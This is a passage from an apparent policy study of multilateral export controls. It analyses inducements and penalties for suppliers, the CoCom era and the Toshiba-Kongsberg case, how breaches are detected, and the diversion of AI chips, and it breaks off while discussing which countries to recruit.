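Downs and two colleagues scored fifty environmental agreements for depth and enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores. All fifty were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Ten specified sanctions, a procedure for imposing them, fines or enforcement under domestic law. The other five were too vague to classify.

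The correlation is strong, but the way the team measured depth weakens it as evidence. They used the change in behaviour since each agreement was signed, a measure Downs calls "admittedly crude". If penalties make governments comply, strong penalties will themselves make an agreement score as deep. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether governments add penalties to demanding agreements or whether penalties make agreements achieve more. Either would be a reason to have penalties, but only the first would show that governments see a need to strengthen them as agreements deepen.

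The sample also leaves out agreements that never came into force and any that the United States refused to sign, and none of the fifty agreements it includes is an export-control regime. With only ten clear cases of enforcement, a few unusual agreements could greatly affect the result.

Changes within a single agreement are more direct evidence of whether enforcement must increase. Under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The Uruguay Round cut trade barriers much further and created the World Trade Organization. Its rulings took effect unless every member rejected them, and the winning country was automatically authorised to retaliate if the loser neither changed its practice nor provided compensation. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments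 without the stronger enforcement. They see a similar pattern in the European Union, whose members strengthened the European Court of Justice as they integrated further. But these are prominent cases, and Downs knew of no data for a systematic test.

The START arms-control treaty is a partial exception, since it reduced the warheads it covered by about 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but question whether START was one of them, because the Soviet political system that had built up the arsenal no longer existed. Either way, a change in what a government wants can lead it to comply without a penalty. In the two-supplier game with scarcity, a government whose φ rises above 12 will restrict without any inducement if it trusts the other government to do the same. Changing a supplier's view of the target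 with evidence may therefore cost less than paying the supplier to restrict.

Governments may also keep penalties weak on purpose. Downs and colleagues suggest that trade ministers prefer penalties that stop constant cheating but leave room for a violation when a powerful industry demands one. Even governments committed to free trade expect such demands. Ministers negotiating export controls have a similar reason for caution, since a firm from their own country may receive the target's best offer. They will probably accept a rising scale of penalties more readily at the start, before anyone knows which firm will get that offer.

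### The temptation falls before it rises

In the tariff model, the temptation to defect keeps rising as an agreement deepens. With a weakest-link item, however, recruiting the last supplier reduces that temptation at first.

As long as another supplier sells the better machine, a government at φ = 4 gains 6 by selling it too. When the last other supplier agrees to restrict, the government becomes pivotal, meaning its decision determines whether the target gets the machine. Selling still adds 6 to profit but now reduces security by 4, so the gain falls to 2. The gain rises to 8 only later, when the target runs short and being the only seller adds 12 to profit instead of 6.

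| Stage | Extra profit from selling | Gain at φ = 4 | Gain at φ = 8 | Fine needed at φ = 4 if members detect half of defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier still sells | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| All restrict, no shortage yet | 6 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| All restrict, target runs short | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Target makes an equally good version | 6 or less | 6 or less | 6 or less | 12 or less |

Organisers can therefore pay less initially if they recruit suppliers together rather than one at a time. Suppose one government offers to pay three suppliers, each at φ = 4, and the same payoffs apply to all of them. If it signs them up one at a time, it must pay the first two 6 each while the third is still selling. If all three promise to start restricting on the same day, it needs to pay each of them only 2. The saving lasts until the shortage begins, when each will want 8.

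The drop also depends on what each government believes about the others. If it thinks there is a 75 percent chance that they are all restricting, the expected security cost of its sale is 3 instead of 4, and its gain is 3. Loyal members therefore need larger inducements to stay when they suspect leaks.

Becoming pivotal may also be enough for one supplier but not for another. In the second row of the table, the government at φ = 8 needs no payment, while its partner at φ = 4 is still tempted. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, make a related point about controlling an epidemic, which they treat as a weakest-link good. They argue that among unequal countries it creates a problem of cooperation as well as coordination.

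Additive items such as AI chips don't have this early drop. With two equal suppliers, a government at φ = 4 loses 2 in security by selling, whatever the other does. Its net gain from selling is 4 both before and after the other joins, and rises to 10 if scarcity raises the extra profit to 12. Payments for controls on chips therefore have to start higher, and recruiting the last supplier doesn't reduce them.

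### When the target makes its own

A home-grown substitute reduces both what the target will pay a foreign seller and the security harm from a foreign sale, so the temptation to sell can rise or fall. Suppose the target develops a machine of quality 1.5, halfway between the older version and the better one. For a government at φ = 4, the security loss from selling the better version falls from 4 to 2. If the extra profit falls only from 12 to 11, the gain from selling rises from 8 to 9. If the extra profit falls to 7, the gain falls to 5. The upward trend therefore reverses once the extra profit from a sale falls faster than the security loss.

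When the target's own machine is as good as the foreign one, selling it the foreign one does not harm security. A foreign firm might still earn 6 in extra profit from such sales, or nothing if the target's government tells its factories to buy domestic machines. Members should stop paying for restraint once the machines are equal, because restraint no longer denies the target anything.

The years just before the target catches up could be the most difficult. A firm that expects to lose its customers to a local rival wants to sell while it still can, and the future benefits of restraint are about to disappear. If the target has a 25 percent chance each year of catching up, a discount factor of 0.95 effectively falls to about 0.71. That is enough to sustain restraint before scarcity, which requires 0.5, but not during scarcity, which requires 0.8.

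China is trying to reach that point with chipmaking equipment. Lind and Mastanduno report that the latest phase of its $50 billion state chip fund aims to make Chinese lithography machines and chip-design software as good as the world's best. Members that pay suppliers to restrict such tools should review the payments whenever the Chinese versions improve, because the amount needed could rise or fall.

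### Paying suppliers and easing trade among members

A government can reward suppliers for restraint or threaten to punish them for a breach. It has to pay for a reward every year that the reward works, but it spends little on a threat unless the threat fails. But suppliers are more likely to welcome a reward, and a threat won't deter anyone if carrying it out would hurt the government more than the breach did.

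Compensation is the most direct reward, but the two-supplier game shows that scarcity can make it too expensive. A government at φ = 8 prefers joint restraint to joint export by 6, so it would pay a partner at φ = 4 up to 6 not to sell. The partner needs only 2 before scarcity but 8 afterwards, which is more than the first government would pay. The members then need a third country's money or a penalty to make up the difference.

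Compensation can also encourage governments to threaten defection. Downs warns that when states that don't comply are given more resources, others may conclude that non-compliance isn't so bad. Similarly, if a supplier is paid after threatening to resume sales, other suppliers may make the same threat. Members can limit this risk by using one published formula for all suppliers of an item and paying only after each year of verified restraint. They could also compensate firms with orders. For instance, a country building its own chip plants could buy machines that the supplier would otherwise have sold to the target.

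Licence-free trade among members is a much cheaper inducement. In the CoCom period, a French firm that wanted to re-export an American item had to apply to Washington for a new licence, as an American exporter would. French companies often depended on such licences, and West German officials complained about the delays. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, an American task force found that getting CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. Exempting trade among members from licensing could therefore be worth a lot to their firms, and it would save work for the government granting the exemption.

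The threat to withdraw the exemption is fairly believable, because withdrawal only restores a normal procedure. But the value of the exemption depends on trade among members and doesn't rise when the target offers more. Licence-free trade also makes diversion easier if one member checks its exports poorly. The exemption seems best suited to the early years, and to governments that need only a small inducement.

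### The Battle Act and the limits of aid

The United States tried using aid as an inducement in the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951 (the Battle Act), which required it to stop aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. In 1949, American aid to Western Europe was about $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe and far larger than any later inducement in CoCom's history.

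Congress let the president continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security. A rival proposal by three senators would have removed this discretion, but the Senate preferred the Battle bill (Mastanduno 1988, *Trade as a strategic weapon*). In 1950, commerce and defence officials had already suggested coercing the allies, but the State Department opposed the idea and prevailed.

The United States never cut off any country's aid under the Act. This could mean that the threat was either effective or irrelevant, since, as Downs points out, a successful deterrent leaves nothing to punish. But *Multilateral Export Control Policy* explains that the United States also agreed to CoCom exceptions because they gave the president grounds for continuing aid. The absence of cut-offs therefore reflected American decisions and doesn't show that the allies never shipped prohibited goods. Publicity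 may have provided some of the deterrence, because the State Department reported each case to Congress with the country, product and value.

The threat also weakened as Europe recovered. By 1955, aid had fallen to about $2.0 billion, and the region's trade with the East had grown to about $2.5 billion. More than three quarters of the remaining aid was military, so cutting it off would have weakened the armies that faced the Soviet Union and defeated the purpose of the controls. Aid is a good inducement when the supplier needs it and the donor could accept ending it, and both conditions were weaker by the mid-1950s than in 1949.

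### Loss of market access

Members can also threaten to close their own markets to a firm that sells to the target. Oil shipping is a good example of why this can work better than a fine. According to Downs and colleagues, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge had little success from 1954 to 1978. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than typical fines. Compliance with the equipment rule was almost perfect. Part of the improvement came from easier inspection, since an official can see whether a ship has the tanks.

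Suppose a toolmaker earns €400 million a year in members' markets and could earn €150 million from a prohibited sale. If members detect half of such sales, a one-year ban from those markets has an expected cost of €200 million and should deter the sale. If scarcity raises the profit from the sale to €450 million, the ban would have to last more than two and a quarter years to deter it.

This threat works best against firms that members could replace. If several companies make similar tools, members' factories can switch suppliers, and the banned firm suffers most. If only one company makes the tool, banning it would close the members' own production lines, and the company knows that. Market bans therefore suit weakest-link items, where the problem is competing sellers.

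### Extraterritorial control and the pipeline dispute

The size of the target's offer matters less under extraterritorial control than under compensation. If a foreign firm can't make its product without the controlled technology, losing that technology would hurt it much more than losing one sale. Lind and Mastanduno quote an American specialist who says that virtually no chip can be made without some American tools or design software.

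The firm's government may still tell it to ignore the control, as happened in the early 1980s. The United States opposed a gas pipeline from Siberia that European countries were working on with the Soviet Union. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to firms abroad. Allied governments said this violated international law and threatened retaliation. The British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviets. Margaret Thatcher said Britain, which faced layoffs because of the sanctions, had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to fulfil the pipeline contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

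The dispute doesn't show that such controls always fail. Washington was responding to events in Poland by asking its allies to give up a civilian energy project they wanted, for a purpose they didn't share. An extraterritorial control on a weapon component that the allies also wanted to keep from the target would probably meet less resistance, and would mainly stop individual firms from cheating.

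Such threats also become less effective as foreign firms design products without American parts. Lind and Mastanduno describe how restrictions on satellite technology encouraged this. They report that American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, though other factors may have contributed.

One way to limit the resentment is to threaten the control but exempt governments that adopt similar rules. When the United States expanded its extraterritorial controls on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it at first exempted Japanese and Dutch suppliers because their governments had pledged to impose comparable restrictions. The allies kept authority over their own firms, but the threat of American controls remained. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit sales to China only "under significant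 duress", so the arrangement was hardly voluntary, even with the exemption.

The table compares the five instruments.

| Instrument | Cost to the government using it | Credibility | Main side effect | When scarcity raises the gain from selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | High, and paid every year | Good if funding is secure | Suppliers may threaten to sell in order to be paid | Payments must rise |
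| Licence-free trade | Low | Good, because withdrawal is simple | Easier diversion through a lax member | Value stays much the same |
| Aid | High, though the aid may serve other purposes | Poor if the donor needs the recipient to be strong | Weakens an ally if withdrawn | Value stays the same, or falls as the recipient grows richer |
| Loss of market access | Low if other suppliers exist | Good against replaceable firms, poor against a sole maker | Higher prices for members' factories | Bans must last longer |
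| Extraterritorial control | Low at first, with lost sales later | Good while firms depend on the technology | Diplomatic disputes, and firms designing out the technology | Still works if the dependence remains |

Founders could start with licence-free trade and modest compensation, while the temptation to undercut the controls is low and they need governments to join. They should agree on market bans at the same time, to use if scarcity raises the gain from undercutting the controls above the compensation they can afford. They would do better to keep extraterritorial control for a few items on which others will remain dependent.

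### How long the control list should be

The cost of inducements also depends on how many items the members try to control. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why even a short list tends to grow. Civilian and military industries share technology, so there is always another product that might help the target's forces. Governments use export controls to respond to foreign-policy crises. And politicians gain by accusing their opponents of leaving loopholes. A longer list means more licence applications for the same officials to check and more lost sales for allies that never saw much danger in the trade.

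CoCom's figures support this only in part. Its embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It shrank to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. The number of entries is only a rough measure, since one entry can cover a single part or a whole class of computers. In the late 1970s the US Defense Department drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad fields, including software and sensors. American officials increasingly wanted to control the knowledge needed to make products as well as the products. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they pressed CoCom to tighten controls even on personal computers in ordinary commercial use.

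The argument for a longer list is that buyers switch to whatever is still for sale. Lind and Mastanduno themselves supply much of the evidence for this. When Washington cut Huawei off from advanced chips, the company built its 5G base stations with older ones. SMIC, which couldn't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, imported more of the less advanced deep ultraviolet machines and used them to make chips that the controls were meant to keep it from making. One AI researcher estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's permitted H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 banned H100s. These substitutes cost more and use more energy, so the controls still raised buyers' expenses, but a narrow list left them substitutes to buy.

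Both arguments can be right about different items, depending on who makes the substitute. If it is made by the same few firms, whose governments already belong to the regime, adding it to the control list requires no new members, although those governments will want more in return. If five new countries make it, and each has a concern of φ = 4, members must offset a total gain of 10 at first and 40 once the target runs short. If the target also makes it, adding it to the list achieves very little.

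Members can agree to remove some items from the control lists in exchange for adding others. In 1954, CoCom cut its three industrial lists from 474 items to 252. According to Mastanduno, American officials persuaded the allies to improve their enforcement in tacit exchange for the shorter lists.

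## Detecting leaks and breaches and deciding how to answer them

Even after members agree on penalties, they have to decide which governments deserve them. When a controlled machine turns up in the target's factory, the exporter's government may have wanted the sale, licensed it carelessly, neglected to police its firms, or made a reasonable effort that a skilled smuggler evaded. Punishing a government that was trying to help could lose its cooperation, and a government that wanted the sale is unlikely to change its mind because its officials receive training.

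### Four failures that look alike

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a probable case of deliberate defection by a CoCom member. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then supported the sale because the Soviets could get such presses from France. Investigators found that the French had shipped their presses without asking CoCom. CoCom still rejected Cyril Bath's sale because France never admitted to the French sales.

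Lax licensing is harder to prove, because officials can say they judged the item harmless. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which issued export licences, let a shipbuilder sell the Soviets a $48.6 million floating dock that could lift 80,000 tons, although Japan's Defense Agency had suggested it could have military uses. Governments can also disagree in good faith. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* found that CoCom members read the same technical limits differently. When it was unclear whether an item was controlled, American firms tended to ask first or refuse the sale, while foreign firms were more likely to ship.

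Many CoCom members policed exports weakly. Few investigated buyers before granting a licence or checked on goods after delivery, according to the National Academies. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

Goods can also disappear despite a government's efforts. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said in August 2025 that an investigation by Japan's trade ministry had found more than 300 lathes made by the Japanese firm Tsugami missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. StateWatch's *Lost machines Japanese Tsugami lathes forge weapons massively reaching Russian defense plants* reports that about 30 had turned up in Russia. The investigation suggests that Japan's government is willing to enforce its controls, though its checks before the sale may not have been good enough.

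Different kinds of evidence help establish different facts about a leak or breach. Trade figures can reveal a large flow, such as the $62 million of Tsugami lathes and parts that StateWatch says Russia imported in 2024, but not which seller or official was at fault. A recovered machine's serial number can lead investigators to its first buyer. Licence files show what officials believed they were approving, but intelligence may be the only evidence of what they privately knew.

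| Failure | Evidence that points to it | Evidence that can mislead | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate defection | Officials knew the item and the buyer, and sales continued after warnings | A denial by officials who believed a firm's false story | Penalties on the government, or a better inducement |
| Lax licensing | Accurate applications that other members would have refused | A single approval that rests on an honest technical disagreement | A common reading of the list, with consultation before sensitive sales |
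| Weak policing | Goods that don't match their licences, with few inspections or prosecutions | A low count of known violations, which may only mean that nobody looked | Staff, legal powers and a deadline, with penalties for the firms |
| Smuggling past a willing government | False papers, sound records and quick arrests after a tip | Large trade flows through the country | Shared intelligence and help with prosecution |

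### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In the mid-1970s Soviet buyers asked Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba Corporation, for advanced milling machines. It refused, and a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled the order. When the Soviets asked again in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. The first refusal had lost the company a sale and, as far as it could tell, hadn't kept the machines from the Soviet Union.

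That account comes from an inquiry that Toshiba Corporation commissioned from an American law firm. The inquiry also concluded that the deception was confined to the subsidiary, a conclusion that served Toshiba's interests. Its finding about the subsidiary's motive is easier to trust because it was so damaging.

The Soviets wanted Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, to supply the machines' computer controls. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988) gives three reasons why Kongsberg's staff agreed to break the rules. The computer division was close to bankruptcy. Its engineers, like many in Europe, thought CoCom existed to protect American industry. Kongsberg also specialised in advanced controls, which the rules barred it from selling to one of its main markets.

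The 1981 contracts covered four machines worth about $17 million, with controls from Kongsberg worth about $2 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. It could move along nine axes at once, which let it cut complicated curved blades. CoCom allowed members to export controls for no more than two axes at once. In 1983, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

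Both firms told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment for a civilian plant. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, and technicians from both companies travelled there to set them up.

Accounts conflict on how the deal was discovered. In one, the Moscow representative of the small Japanese trading firm that had arranged it lost his job, tried to get money for his silence, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from other clues. King's College London notes that the deal may have been discovered by more than one route.

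### Why Tokyo's denials were hard to read

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal by an official who worked on the case, gives a chronology. The United States first raised the alleged violations with Japan in early to mid-1986, and Japan denied them. An American under secretary of defence raised them again in December with better intelligence, but Japan rejected the claims, using information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway soon began a serious investigation, while Japan issued another denial. Japan started its own inquiry only after press reports in the spring had stirred up Congress, and it admitted the violations between May and July.

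According to Time, MITI's first inquiry had failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The truth came out when the police questioned them. But Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a MITI memo had described ways around CoCom's rules. If those reports were right, some MITI officials were complicit in deceiving their own ministry.

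An invented example shows how much a denial should count. Suppose other members think there is a 70 percent chance that a government is willing but weak, and a 30 percent chance that it is protecting the sale. The weak government would wrongly reject a sound tip 40 percent of the time, and the complicit one 90 percent of the time. After one rejection, the chance that it is willing is

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 51 percent

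A second, independent rejection would lower the figure to 32 percent. But if the government has only repeated what the firm told it, as Tokyo did in December 1986, the second rejection adds almost no evidence, so the figure should stay near 51 percent. Members would learn more by asking the government to test the firm's story, for example by searching the firm's offices before anyone can destroy the records.

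France reacted very differently to a tip about Forest Line, formerly Ratier-Forest. Unnamed American sources in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* said they had told the French early in the year about the company's sales of heavy milling equipment. In April, French authorities announced four arrests. The quick arrests are good evidence that the government was willing to act, at least at the time of the tip, but they don't show that earlier French officials had tried to stop such sales.

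### How much proof each response needs

The article in the CIA's journal distinguishes an intelligence case from a legal one. In August 1987 the CIA found evidence, which it considered strong but not conclusive, that Toshiba Corporation itself had passed microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Tokyo denied it. The evidence mattered because the main argument against punishing the parent company was that it hadn't known about its subsidiary's sales. One defence official said the CIA should brief only what it could prove in court, while another official said the United States had sent troops into countries on less evidence.

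A regime can avoid some of this argument by requiring more proof for costlier responses. If acting on a true allegation gains G, and acting on a false one loses L, a response is worthwhile when the probability that the allegation is true exceeds

L ÷ (L + G)

Suppose a private request for an inquiry gains 4 if the allegation is true and loses 1 if it is false. The request is worth making if the probability that the allegation is true exceeds 20 percent. Public sanctions that would gain 8 if it is true and lose 12 if it is false require a probability above 60 percent. With these numbers, evidence too weak for sanctions can still justify asking a government to search a firm's records.

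Officials also need to know who is interpreting the intelligence. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the findings to argue for more spending on submarines. State Department officials wanted the findings to reach Japan quickly while these helped in negotiations, but insisted on a slower review by all the intelligence agencies once they thought the CIA's information was hurting their case. Members would take longer to prepare a joint assessment, but one ministry would find it harder to slant for its own purposes.

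### What happened to the firms

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London gives an estimated cost of more than $100 million, several times the value of the machines. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned, as did the president of Toshiba Machine. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. Norwegian police also found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most could control three axes instead of the permitted two, which Wicken considers a minor gain for Soviet industry.

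The criminal penalties in Japan were much lighter. A court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Prosecutors could charge them only over later exports of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for charges over the machines had expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

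The U.S. Senate voted to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. Time put the potential loss to Toshiba at $2.8 billion a year. American companies including IBM and AT&T lobbied against the ban, and Apple said it relied on Toshiba to make one of its printers. The Reagan administration also objected. In a September 1987 statement, the White House said the real problem lay in national control systems, which allied governments were responsible for fixing (Reagan Library, 1987).

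The sanctions that took effect in December 1988 were narrower. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg's trading company or either parent for three years, with some exceptions. It also banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and the trading company. Galeev and Sastry are therefore wrong to say in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the United States fully banned Toshiba's products. Washington relied on diplomatic pressure to change how the Japanese and Norwegian governments acted.

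Congress also provided for later cases. The U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* requires the president, with some exceptions, to sanction a foreign firm for two to five years if it breaks a CoCom member's controls and substantially improves Soviet-bloc capabilities in fields such as submarine warfare. It refers specifically to CoCom and the Soviet bloc, so a new regime would need its own version.

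### What changed in Japanese and Norwegian law

Japan had been enforcing CoCom's rules on doubtful legal authority. In 1969 MITI had refused to let the organisers of a trade exhibition take 19 of almost 3,000 items to China. A Tokyo court ruled that the law let the ministry restrict exports only for economic reasons. MITI kept enforcing the rules anyway, and exporters rarely challenged it, according to a review of Japan's controls by the Nomos Corporation. The table is based on that review.

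| Japanese controls | Before the case | After the 1987 reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusing an export | Economic reasons | Also international peace and security |
| Longest prison term | 3 years | 5 years |
| Time limit for prosecution | 3 years | 5 years |
| Longest ban on exporting | 1 year | 3 years |
| Maximum fine | ¥1 million or 3 times the shipment's value | ¥2 million or 5 times the shipment's value |
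| Attempted illegal exports | No penalty under the export law | Punishable |
| MITI export-control staff | 40 | 103 |

Wrubel had earlier reported a plan to increase the number of inspectors from 34 to 80, so the two counts probably cover different jobs. The longer time limit for prosecution, five years, may have been the most useful change. Toshiba Machine shipped the machines in 1983 and 1984, so a five-year limit would have let prosecutors charge the firm for those shipments in 1987. The old maximum fine was already three times the machines' value.

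MITI also asked exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. Almost 2,200 companies had done so by about 1990, and the ministry had approved nearly 700 of the programmes.

Norway passed a new export-control act in December 1987. A later text of the act, published by the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005), covers services and technology as well as goods, and lets the ministry inspect companies' premises and records. A person who deliberately breaks the law, or lies to get a licence, faces up to five years in prison. Someone who breaks it through negligence faces up to two years.

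### Capacity or punishment

These reforms added staff and increased penalties, drawing on both sides of a long argument about why states break agreements. In *On compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. In their view, researchers start by assuming either that states usually comply or that they cheat whenever it benefits them, and the first assumption is more useful. They trace most breaches to unclear rules, governments that lack the means to carry out their promises, and conditions that change faster than governments can adapt. This management school recommends clearer rules, technical help and openness about each member's conduct.

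The enforcement school of Downs and colleagues holds that good compliance with shallow agreements is a poor predictor of compliance with demanding ones, such as export controls on a scarce and profitable item.

The management school explains the two governments' conduct fairly well. Norway had six licensing officials, Japan's ministry lacked clear legal authority, and neither country's customs service was equipped to check physically whether a machine matched its papers. The management school also explains many ordinary violations. TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies* (2026) reports the Japanese trade ministry's analysis of violations in the 2024 fiscal year. The most common cause, at 32 percent, was that a firm had never checked whether its product was on the control list, or had assumed that it wasn't. Such figures probably understate deliberate violations, because firms hide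 them. They also count a paperwork error on a minor part the same as the sale of a propeller mill.

Toshiba Machine disguised its product, which a company wouldn't do if it believed the sale was allowed, so unclear rules don't explain its decision. It wanted the order, had already lost one by obeying the rules, and faced little risk of serious punishment. Kongsberg's 13 years of illegal exports suggest that the chance of detection was also low. France's unreported presses also fit the enforcement school better, since a government that wanted to comply could have asked CoCom.

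The two schools focus mainly on states, but export controls also depend on firms, which can deceive their own governments. A weak government may need help catching a firm that should be punished, and it may also need pressure to use that help. Norway started investigating before Congress threatened anyone, though Wicken says its authorities at first reacted calmly to the American approach. Japan rejected quiet warnings for about a year and acted only after the affair became public.

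Both governments had announced their reforms by September 1987, more than a year before the American sanctions took effect, so the sanctions themselves can't have caused the reforms, though the threat of sanctions might have. In papers from that month, released by the CIA, the State Department predicted that punishing the firms would reduce allied cooperation. About two years later, the Nomos Corporation described regular meetings between American and Japanese officials and exchanges of licensing staff. The worst predictions were therefore wrong, though Congress had by then dropped the import ban on Toshiba Corporation.

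A regime could first offer the government staff, training and intelligence, and set a deadline for it to investigate. If the government refuses, or if sales of the same kind continue after it has the means to prevent them, members have good reason to treat the breach as defection. Firms that lied should face penalties from the start.

The response also has to be predictable to deter anyone. A sales manager in 1981 could hardly have foreseen the American anger of 1987. Galeev and Sastry point out that earlier diversions of semiconductor equipment and computers had produced no comparable American reaction, even though they directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. Wicken attributes the anger in 1987 largely to the trade deficit with Japan, resentment of allies, and a Pentagon office that was defending strict controls against their critics in Congress.

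### How much difference CoCom made

Estimates of what CoCom achieved are few and weak. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, as Lind and Mastanduno report. Mountain had helped run the policy that he was assessing. The figure is also for the whole lead, of which the controls were only one cause. What officials would like to know is

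effect of controls = lead with controls − lead without controls

and nobody could observe the second lead. If the Soviets were four years behind and would have been three years behind without CoCom, the controls were worth one year.

According to another estimate from the period, the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years to 4–6. If that is right, the Soviets gained four to eight years, but they might have gained more without CoCom, so the gain doesn't show that CoCom failed. The two estimates probably measure different things, since a country can be three years behind in designing a chip and ten years behind in making it in large numbers.

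Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Part of the Soviet lag had nothing to do with export controls. Galeev and Sastry describe how a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competed for the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno think this sort of inefficiency may have been the main reason the Soviets stayed behind.

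The damage from a single breach is no easier to estimate. A Pentagon official thought the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale had saved the Soviets seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25–30 billion. King's College London found estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials changed their minds about which machines had made submarine propellers, and the Soviets were also making their submarines quieter by other means. Members would have to settle such questions before they could tie a penalty to the harm, which is a practical reason to base the penalty on the firm's gain instead.

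### What sellers can't see after an AI chip leaves

AI chips are small, numerous and easy to resell, whereas a 100-tonne propeller mill is hard to move once a shipyard has installed it. Galeev and Sastry say that CoCom often lost track of goods after they left the factory, and see the same weakness in current controls. They quote Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, who warned in a proposal for a chip registry that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau "does not know where exported AI chips are". A seller can check the buyer's name, stated purpose and delivery address, but those checks can't establish where the chip is a year later, who owns it or who is using it.

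Diversion is hard to measure. Seizures give only a minimum figure. An analyst can instead subtract the chips that buyers can account for from the number sold, but a small error in the count changes the result a lot. If firms sell five million chips and the analyst can account for between 95 and 99 percent of them, between 50,000 and 250,000 are missing. Some of those will be in warehouses, or in data centres that don't publish their purchases.

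The largest leak may come from chips made directly for a banned customer rather than from resale. Galeev and Sastry write that TSMC may have made millions of controlled high-end AI chips for Huawei despite the restrictions. Even one million would be fifty times the 20,000 smuggled chips in the earlier example. Customs officers looking for smuggled processors wouldn't catch these chips, so the manufacturer has to find out who is really placing the order.

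Inspections are the obvious way to check what happens to goods after a sale, but they need a lot of staff. Suppose a hundred data centres have bought controlled chips and five have passed them on. Inspectors who visit ten at random have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. They would have to visit 45 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Inspectors can improve those odds by using tips and trade data to choose where to look first.

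Fewer inspections also make penalties less effective. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the United States can imprison a wilful violator for up to 20 years and impose a civil fine of up to twice the transaction's value. If half the sale price is profit, the maximum fine outweighs the profit only when the chance of having to pay it is above 25 percent.

A registry of the chips that should be in each building would let inspectors notice when some were missing, but it would not show who was using the rest. A company in the target country can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing anything, and an inspector who counted the chips there would find none missing. To detect that kind of use, members would need the data centre's customer records and a way to verify the customers' identities.

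## Widening the membership

Better enforcement among members does little to stop goods from leaking through countries outside the regime. To reduce those leaks, the founders have to decide which countries to recruit next, what to offer them, and which to leave out. The best choice depends on how individual countries' restraint combines to limit access to the item being controlled.

### Whom to approach next

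Suppose the founders refuse to sell a target advanced machine tools or AI chips, but four outsiders still trade with it. In the invented figures below, tools range in quality from 0 to 10, and an outsider's restraint is 10 minus the quality of the best tool it lets the target have. The last column counts chips by computing power, so four chips at a quarter of the standard speed count as one standard chip.

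| Outsider | Best tool the target gets from it | Restraint on tools | Standard AI chips it could supply in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rival supplier | 5 | 5 | 300,000 |
| Small maker of an equal tool | 9 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Transit hub that makes neither | 7 | 3 | 60,000 |
| Low-end producer | 4 | 6 | 50,000 |

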